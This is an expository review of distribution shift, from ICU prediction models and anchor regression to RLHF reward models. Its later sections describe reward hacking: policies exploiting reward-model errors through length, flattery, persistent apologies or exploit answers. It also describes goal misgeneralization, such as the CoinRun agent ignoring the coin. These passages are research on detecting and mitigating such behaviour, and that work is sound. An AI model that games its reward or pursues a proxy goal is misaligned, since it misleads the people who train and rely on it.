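Hospital practice also affects the measured outcome. The study's definition of sepsis requires that doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which could make the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

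By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Testing general methods on four databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy models lost at new hospitals under more uniform definitions. They combined 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases (one Dutch, one Swiss and two American) and trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. AUROC usually fell when a model moved to a new database. The largest drop was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model trained in Amsterdam and tested on an American database.

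Models trained on three databases together were usually about as accurate on the fourth as the model trained on the best single database. This is useful because a developer does not know in advance which database will be the best match. In *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023) also found that models trained on several groups of patients can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group.

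Rockenschaub and colleagues then tested five methods designed to improve performance in new environments. None consistently did better than ordinary training on the pooled data. The table shows the AUROC of three of the methods for kidney injury, with each database in turn as the new environment.

| Method | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU (US) | MIMIC-IV (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
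| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx penalises differences in average loss between the training databases. It raised AUROC by 0.07 on the Swiss data but lowered it by 0.15 on eICU, and a developer without data from the new hospital could not have predicted which would happen. GroupDRO was the safest choice because, across all 12 combinations of outcome and database, it was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was significantly better in two.

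A model can also be less accurate at a new hospital than a locally trained model would be, even if its AUROC doesn't fall. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, where a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough local patients. The difference between the two models' AUROCs measures regret, while the external model's AUROC alone also depends on how hard the local patients' outcomes are to predict.

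### Nine databases and four outcomes

The largest test of anchor regression on medical data is *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, by Malte Londschien and three co-authors. Its data come from nine databases and cover about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations.

| Database | Source | Patients | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | Core |
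| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | Core |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | Core |
| MIMIC-III | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | Core |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | Core |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | Core |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 | Held out |
| PICdb | Chinese children's hospital | 12,565 | Held out |
| Zigong | Chinese patients with suspected infection | 2,583 | Held out |

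The researchers expected the three held-out databases to differ most from the rest because of their patients or the variables they record. They never used these three to train the external models in the main tests. They tested a model trained on five core databases on the sixth, repeating this for each core database, and tested a model trained on all six on each held-out database.

The models predicted four outcomes: circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, the logarithm of blood lactate in 4 hours, and the logarithm of creatinine in 24 hours. Lactate rises in circulatory failure and creatinine in kidney failure. The 100 to 200 features for each task summarised recent measurements and treatments. Some features recorded how often staff had taken each measurement, so the models could learn directly from staff's decisions to order tests.

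The anchor was the source database. Londschien and his co-authors expect causal relations, such as the effect of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), to be stable. The association between vasopressors and death is less stable because doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients, and hospitals differ in how readily they do so.

Outcome definitions differed between the databases. PICdb and Zigong contain very few blood-pressure measurements, so the researchers had to use a different rule there to decide when a patient did not have circulatory failure. They also relaxed the rule for kidney injury in all three held-out databases, which seldom record urine output. For these two outcomes, errors in the held-out databases therefore reflect changed definitions as well as different patients and practices.

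### Anchor boosting

Londschien and his co-authors tested linear anchor regression and a version for decision trees, which they call anchor boosting. Ordinary boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects part of the error that remains. Anchor boosting does the same for the anchor objective, which also penalises differences between the databases' average residuals. For a numerical outcome, it repeats three steps:

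1. For each observation, take the residual and add (γ − 1) times the average residual in that observation's database.
2. Fit a small tree that predicts these values from the patient's features.
3. Find the output for each of the tree's groups that minimises the anchor objective, and add a tenth of that output to the predictions.

For example, suppose two patients each have a residual of 1, and the average residual is 0.4 in the first patient's database and −0.4 in the second's. With γ = 5, the first step gives 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 for the first patient and 1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6 for the second. Ordinary boosting would give both patients a value of 1. The patient's database is not an input to the tree, so the tree can use only medical features to reduce the difference between the averages.

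The third step prevents the algorithm from overcorrecting. Suppose a tree puts all the patients from the first database, and nobody else, into one group. The average value from the first step is then 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 2, five times the correction that these patients need. Minimising the objective gives the right value, 0.4. Bühlmann's earlier version of anchor boosting did not include this step. When Londschien and his co-authors left it out, the algorithm broke down for γ of 50 or more, even when each tree had very little weight.

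For yes-or-no outcomes, the method uses the score residuals of Kook and colleagues but replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. This makes the objective convex, so any minimum the algorithm finds is a global one.

The worst-case theorem does not cover boosted trees. Outside the range of the training data, a tree's prediction stays constant, so an extreme measurement cannot produce an extreme prediction. This is conservative, but the predictions will be wrong if the true relation keeps rising or falling beyond that range.

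### The size of the gains

For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on PICdb. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved a measure of how well the model identifies patients who develop it. The improvement was about 1% on some databases and 4% on PICdb. The results for lactate and circulatory failure were less consistent, but the databases where predictions improved were often the held-out ones.

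PICdb benefited most in percentage terms and also differs most from the training data. Its patients are children, whose average log creatinine is −0.38, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 in the core databases.

To judge whether a 1% reduction matters, the researchers trained models on small samples from each target database and counted how many local patients it took to match the external model. The error falls slowly as the sample grows, so a small reduction can be equivalent to adding many patients. In the best cases, matching the anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the same model without the anchor penalty. These cases were boosting on MIMIC-III and the linear method on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. On PICdb, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the anchor models, so the 3% reduction there was equivalent to adding only a few patients.

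The result for MIMIC-III is weaker evidence about new hospitals because its patients come from the same Boston hospital as those in MIMIC-IV, which was in the training data. The hospital changed its record system in 2008, so this test mainly measures a shift over time and between record systems.

These results are more encouraging than those of Rockenschaub and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare. Londschien and his co-authors trained on five or six databases instead of three, and used linear models and trees instead of neural networks. Neither group tested the other's methods. The choice of measure also matters. If a model overestimates every patient's risk by the same amount, correcting this reduces squared error but does not change AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The anchor penalty targets this kind of average error. Correcting it cannot explain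 all of the gains, however, since the measure for kidney injury also depends only on ranking.

### Choosing γ for a new hospital

The gains above come from plots of each target database's error over a range of γ, so they show what the method can achieve with a good choice of γ. A developer has to choose one value before seeing any outcomes from the new hospital, and may gain less or nothing.

Londschien and his co-authors also tried choosing γ by cross-validation, holding out one training database at a time and minimising the average error over the held-out databases. This typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. The core databases all mainly contain adults, so this procedure cannot account for the shift to a children's hospital.

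Minimising the largest held-out error would not solve this problem, because the databases differed far more in how hard their outcomes were to predict than in how much the anchor penalty helped. These differences in difficulty also violate the linear theory's assumption that the noise is the same everywhere.

A developer could instead set γ from a judgement about the size of future shifts. But in the linear models, the best γ also fell as the ordinary penalty on coefficient size rose. The same expected shift could therefore require a γ of 50 with one ordinary penalty and a γ of 5 with a penalty ten times as strong. The researchers know of no explanation for this. They saw no clear similar pattern for boosting when they varied the number and depth of the trees.

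### Diagnosis codes as imperfect anchors

An anchor must not be affected by any other variable in the model. Diagnosis codes violate this requirement because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay and they depend on how the illness developed. Londschien and his co-authors used them as anchors anyway, to find out how much the violation matters. They also tried individual patients as anchors, and a combination of database, admission type, insurance, ward and year.

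With the linear method, each of these anchors reduced the error in predicting lactate on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb for some γ above 1. Results for boosting were similar but noisier. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* concludes that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which is encouraging for hospitals whose records contain no ideal anchor.

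Alternatively, if very different anchors all help on the same databases, the penalty may partly work as general regularisation instead of protecting against the particular shifts that each anchor marks. The interaction between γ and the ordinary penalty would fit this explanation. One test would be to use randomly assigned groups of patients as the anchor, since these contain no information about shifts. If they helped as much as diagnosis codes, the gain from the codes would not be evidence that they had identified relevant shifts.

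### When to use local patients

The external models were often inaccurate at new hospitals, with or without the anchor penalty. Londschien and his co-authors therefore studied how the best strategy changes as a hospital collects its own patients with known outcomes. They found three regimes:

- With very few local patients, it is best to use the external model unchanged.
- With more, it is best to refit the external model to the local patients.
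- With a large number, it is best to ignore the external data and train a new model locally.

To refit a linear model, they minimised the error on local patients plus a penalty on the squared distance between the new coefficients and the external ones. For boosting, they kept the rules that each tree uses to group patients and updated only the output for each group. For example, if a group's output was 0.30 in the external model and local patients suggest 0.10, a weight of 0.6 on the external value gives 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. Updating only the outputs requires fewer patients than relearning the rules.

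Local outcomes also make γ easier to choose, because the researchers could select both it and the weight on the external model by cross-validation on the local patients. In intensive care, these outcomes arrive quickly (lactate after 4 hours, kidney injury after 48), so a hospital may not need to relearn relations from unlabelled cases.

For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped being useful once a hospital had data from 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. Burger and others trained a large neural network on intensive-care data and also found that their external model was as useful as data from several thousand local patients. In their study, quadrupling the external data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data.

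The time it takes to collect these patients varies a lot. On PICdb, the external data were worth only about 100 local patients for creatinine. That database has usable creatinine data for about 5,000 patients over nine years, so a similar hospital would have 100 after about two months and could soon do better with its own data than with a model for adults.

At the other extreme, the Amsterdam database gained about 1,200 patients a year for the kidney-injury task. At that rate, a hospital would need over a year to collect 1,500 patients and more than 12 years to collect 15,000. In that time it might change its treatments or its record system, as the Boston hospital did, and its own earliest patients would then come from a different environment than its current ones.

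## Learned goals and reward models under deployment shift

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response to a prompt. They fit the reward model to pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The reward model gives each response a score s, and developers usually assume that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), so a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores.

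People tend to prefer responses that are accurate and relevant. The responses they prefer also tend to be longer, neatly formatted and in agreement with the user. A reward model can use these features to predict preferences, but the features are unstable because a policy can make a response longer without making it better.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a similar problem in models that judge between two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the changed data.

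### A shift the developer helps to create

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy (the model before this training). The best policy under this objective multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(s/β), where s is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. If one response scores one point more than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

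The developer therefore influences the size of the shift by choosing β, whereas a hospital model's developer cannot control how much the next hospital differs. But where the policy moves depends partly on the reward model's errors, which the developer does not know.

For example, suppose the base policy gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Reward model's score |
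|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.95% | −1 | −1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | −5 | 5 |

The score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.95 under the base policy, but a policy that maximises the score always produces the exploit, which has a true reward of −5.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reward r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy produces. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars influence traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. When optimised for average speed, the cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway but leaves drivers stuck on the ramps.

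### A bound on the loss

Let G be a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r)[G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new probability ÷ base probability)² under the base policy, minus 1. The bound holds if everything the new policy might do has nonzero probability under the base policy.

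To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy, so the change in the remainder's average, G̃ − rG, is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

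A developer can maximise the right-hand side without seeing the true reward by maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. In the example, λ is 0.31. The table compares this penalty with the KL penalty.

| Policy | Share of exploits | Average score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 1.1% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
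| KL penalty, β = 1 | 8.8% | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 85.4% | 4.41 | −4.13 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 0.31 | 1.6% | 1.06 | 0.90 |

No value of β gives a true reward above 0.46 here. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, while χ² depends on the ratio itself, so χ² penalizes a large increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily.

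With anchor regression, a developer chooses γ based on the size of the shift they expect. With a reward model, the correlation r between the score and the true reward determines how large a shift to allow, but r can be hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 answers from the base policy has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. In that case, the score would match the true reward perfectly across the sample, so r would appear to be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

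Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on several tasks. In most of them, they applied χ² to the policy's occupancy, meaning how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. A slightly lower insulin dose is a small change in action, but repeating it can lead to dangerous glucose levels that the base policy rarely produces. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, occupancy and action penalties are equivalent. The table shows true reward (higher is better).

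| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for true human preferences. The advantage of χ² over KL there was also smaller than the variation between KL runs. The evidence is stronger for penalising occupancy in long tasks than for replacing KL with χ² in chatbots.

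### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely. They write the proxy as true utility plus an error and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could raise this probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average score. The next table shows how far the policy has to move.

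| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As t increases, the KL divergence approaches zero, so for any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and still gains 10 points from errors alone. The same construction works for any gain. If the error were normal with variance 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a KL divergence near zero and no more true utility than the base policy.

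They also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This does not contradict the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, who use χ² and assume finite variances. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes a transformed version of χ². Limiting such a divergence prevents unlimited reward inflation for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones. That class excludes power laws such as 1/t³, but a limit on χ² still caps the gain in this case because the error has a finite variance. Limiting the inflation does not guarantee that true reward improves.

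Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that used the best text they found in 1% of its responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors in those two models are light-tailed, but both models are several years old, and Kwa and colleagues expect that errors and utility are not independent in practice. Light tails also don't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In the three-answer example, no score exceeds 5, but the policy with β = 0.5 still mostly gives exploits.

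### Training reward models to ignore unstable features

A developer can also change the reward model itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the usual preference loss. For length, they sort responses into bins and minimise

preference loss + λ × (sum over pairs of bins of the difference between their score distributions).

They measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the scores. Increasing λ moves the model towards full invariance, much as increasing γ does in anchor regression. However, the bins are values of the unstable feature itself, whereas an anchor marks environments.

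The unconditional version of the method compares all responses. Suppose 70% of long responses and 40% of short ones were the preferred response in their pair. An accurate reward model would give long responses higher average scores even if it ignored length, and the penalty would discourage this difference. The conditional version avoids this problem by comparing preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

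Wang and colleagues tested flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They sampled 50 responses to each test prompt from the trained policy. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% for the unconditional version and 19.8% for the conditional one.

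In another test, they edited collections of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages the results over three concepts per collection. Bias is how strongly, on average, the policy favours one label when the concept appears.

| | Yelp accuracy (bias) | IMDB accuracy (bias) | Amazon accuracy (bias) |
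|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% (13.9) | 73.9% (18.2) | 67.0% (9.9) |
| Unconditional | 97.7% (3.8) | 88.0% (11.7) | 65.3% (2.3) |
| Conditional | 98.6% (0.6) | 57.6% (6.2) | 82.4% (1.8) |

The conditional version had the least bias in every collection, but on IMDB it lost 16 points of accuracy and did little better than guessing. The large gains elsewhere are also hard to interpret. About 70% accuracy is low for an eight-billion-parameter model on such a simple task, so the ordinary training may have gone wrong in other ways. These experiments measure the trained policy, so they do not show how much accuracy the reward model loses on ordinary preference pairs.

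Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do report this. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial training pair:

- For causal pairs, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- For neutral pairs, the researchers attach two responses to an unrelated prompt, for which both are useless. The label is a tie, so the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or style.

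The developer does not need to list the unstable features, but the researchers assume that the relation between the causal qualities and human preference would stay the same if the annotators or the source of responses changed. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference tests, for one nine-billion-parameter model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

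| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

On the Chat test, Crome was 0.3 to 1.5 points less accurate than ordinary training with all three base models and both types of reward model. This loss is small compared with the gains elsewhere. But the artificial pairs also train the model on accuracy and safety, so the gains do not come from invariance alone. A version with causal pairs but no neutral ones was less robust, which is better evidence that the neutral pairs (ties) help.

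Crome's lead also grew with more optimisation. The researchers generated N responses to each prompt, let each reward model choose the best, and had GPT-4 compare the two choices. At N = 4, Crome's choice beat the ordinary model's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. At N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The researchers kept the weight on the neutral pairs at 1 throughout, so they did not test whether a smaller weight would recover the lost accuracy on ordinary chat.

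### When length is informative

A request for a detailed explanation usually needs a longer answer than a request for a date. Removing every effect of length on reward can therefore discard a useful signal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bu and others examined two methods that weaken the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy on preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

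In mathematical reasoning too, *CoLD* (2025) reports that a plain length penalty shortened solutions without improving correctness and could lower accuracy, perhaps because it removed useful steps. Some recent reward models already overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics problems with answers of varying length, and found that an older model favoured long answers while state-of-the-art ones could penalise them. Its stated goal is that length should not affect the scores of equally correct answers, so a reward model could still prefer a long answer that contains more correct information.

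Reward models can sometimes be made less sensitive to length without losing accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the lowest correlation between score and length among the methods it compares, with no loss in the trained policy's reasoning and knowledge. The correlation was still 0.47, so the method removed only part of the influence of length. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens a stable feature by rewarding responses from which a model can reconstruct the prompt's intent, and leaves the unstable features alone. This method raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% for a nine-billion-parameter model.

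### Anchor penalties for reward models

No published work appears to test anchor regression on a reward model. Two recent methods have similar names but do something else. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses one trusted context as its "anchor" and penalises worse performance in other contexts. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a method called ANCHOR to keep a reward model's internal representations close to those of a frozen pretrained model.

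Applying anchor regression directly to reward models would need a small change to the method. The natural anchors are the group of annotators or the model that wrote the responses. The version of anchor regression for two-class outcomes penalises differences between predicted and observed frequencies in each environment. But the order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary. If it is random, the first response wins half the time in every environment and any reward model predicts this correctly on average, so the penalty would always be zero.

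Placing the longer response first would solve this. If the longer response wins 70% of the time with one group of annotators and 50% with another, a model that predicts 60% for both has average residuals of 0.1 and −0.1, and the penalty can act on them. It is not known whether this would improve a trained policy. Differences between annotators may also be weak predictors of the directions in which a policy will move.

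### Learned goals

A policy can also fail when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

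They call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. It requires a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not later. In this experiment, the proxy is the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins placed anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach cheese near one corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

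*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why including a few training levels where a proxy goal leads the agent astray may not be enough to stop the agent from learning that proxy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and such levels make up 1% of training. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average reward, it can produce this agent, even though the agent could lose all the available reward if every level were like that 1%.

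The proposed remedy is to minimise the largest expected regret over all levels. The agent can see where the coin or cheese is, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and have zero regret. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.02 of this minimum falls at most 0.02 short of the optimal expected reward in any level, and so under any mix of levels. Maximising the worst-case reward would not give this guarantee, because an unsolvable level gives every policy the same low reward.

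Here the intended goal is visible, so the agent can pursue it without losing reward in training. The difficulty is giving the agent enough incentive to learn it. In the running example, by contrast, H is hidden and no slope has zero regret for every shift.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralised until this share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. Regret-based training, in which an algorithm keeps selecting levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of optimal performance, usually prevented misgeneralisation at a smaller share. In the game with cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%.

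However, the algorithm has to estimate regret. One estimate compares the agent's recent reward in a level with its highest reward there so far, so it is too low if the agent has never done well in that level. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, this error made one regret-based method perform worse than ordinary training. With exact regret, the same method succeeded in all three games at every positive share of separating levels tested, down to 0.001%. If training contains no separating levels and the algorithm cannot create any, it has none to select. The method also needs correct rewards in those rare levels, which a learned reward model may not provide.

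### Shifts that follow the model's errors

The anchor regression theorem assumes the same set of possible shifts for every predictor, but the shift a policy causes depends on the reward model it is optimized against. If the features are normal under the base policy, with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward model's score is linear in them with weights b, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β moves the feature means by Σb/β.

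Suppose length and the number of headings each have variance 1 and a weight of 0.5 in the reward model, and their correlation is 0.6. With β = 1, the policy increases both by 0.80. If the developer removes length from the reward model and refits it, the weight on headings rises to 0.8 because headings partly predict length. The policy then still increases headings by 0.80, and it increases length by 0.48 because the two are correlated. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this redirection as a general risk of correcting one bias at a time.

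A policy can exploit reward model errors that nobody listed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

One response is to update the reward model as the policy changes, which resembles relearning unstable features at deployment. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits the reward model, giving more weight to training responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This significantly improved summaries and chatbot responses over baseline methods. But reweighting cannot add information about exploits that the preference data doesn't cover. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to avoid overestimating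 unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with this reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas policies trained with an ordinary reward model needed the penalty.

Failures can also be more abrupt than in the linear examples. In the running example, the error of OLS rises smoothly with the shift, so moderate shifts give some warning of larger ones. In the three-answer example, however, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of exploits from 9% to 85%. The CoinRun agent earns the full reward by running to the end of the level whenever the coin is there, so testing it on more such levels would give no warning that it had learned the wrong goal.
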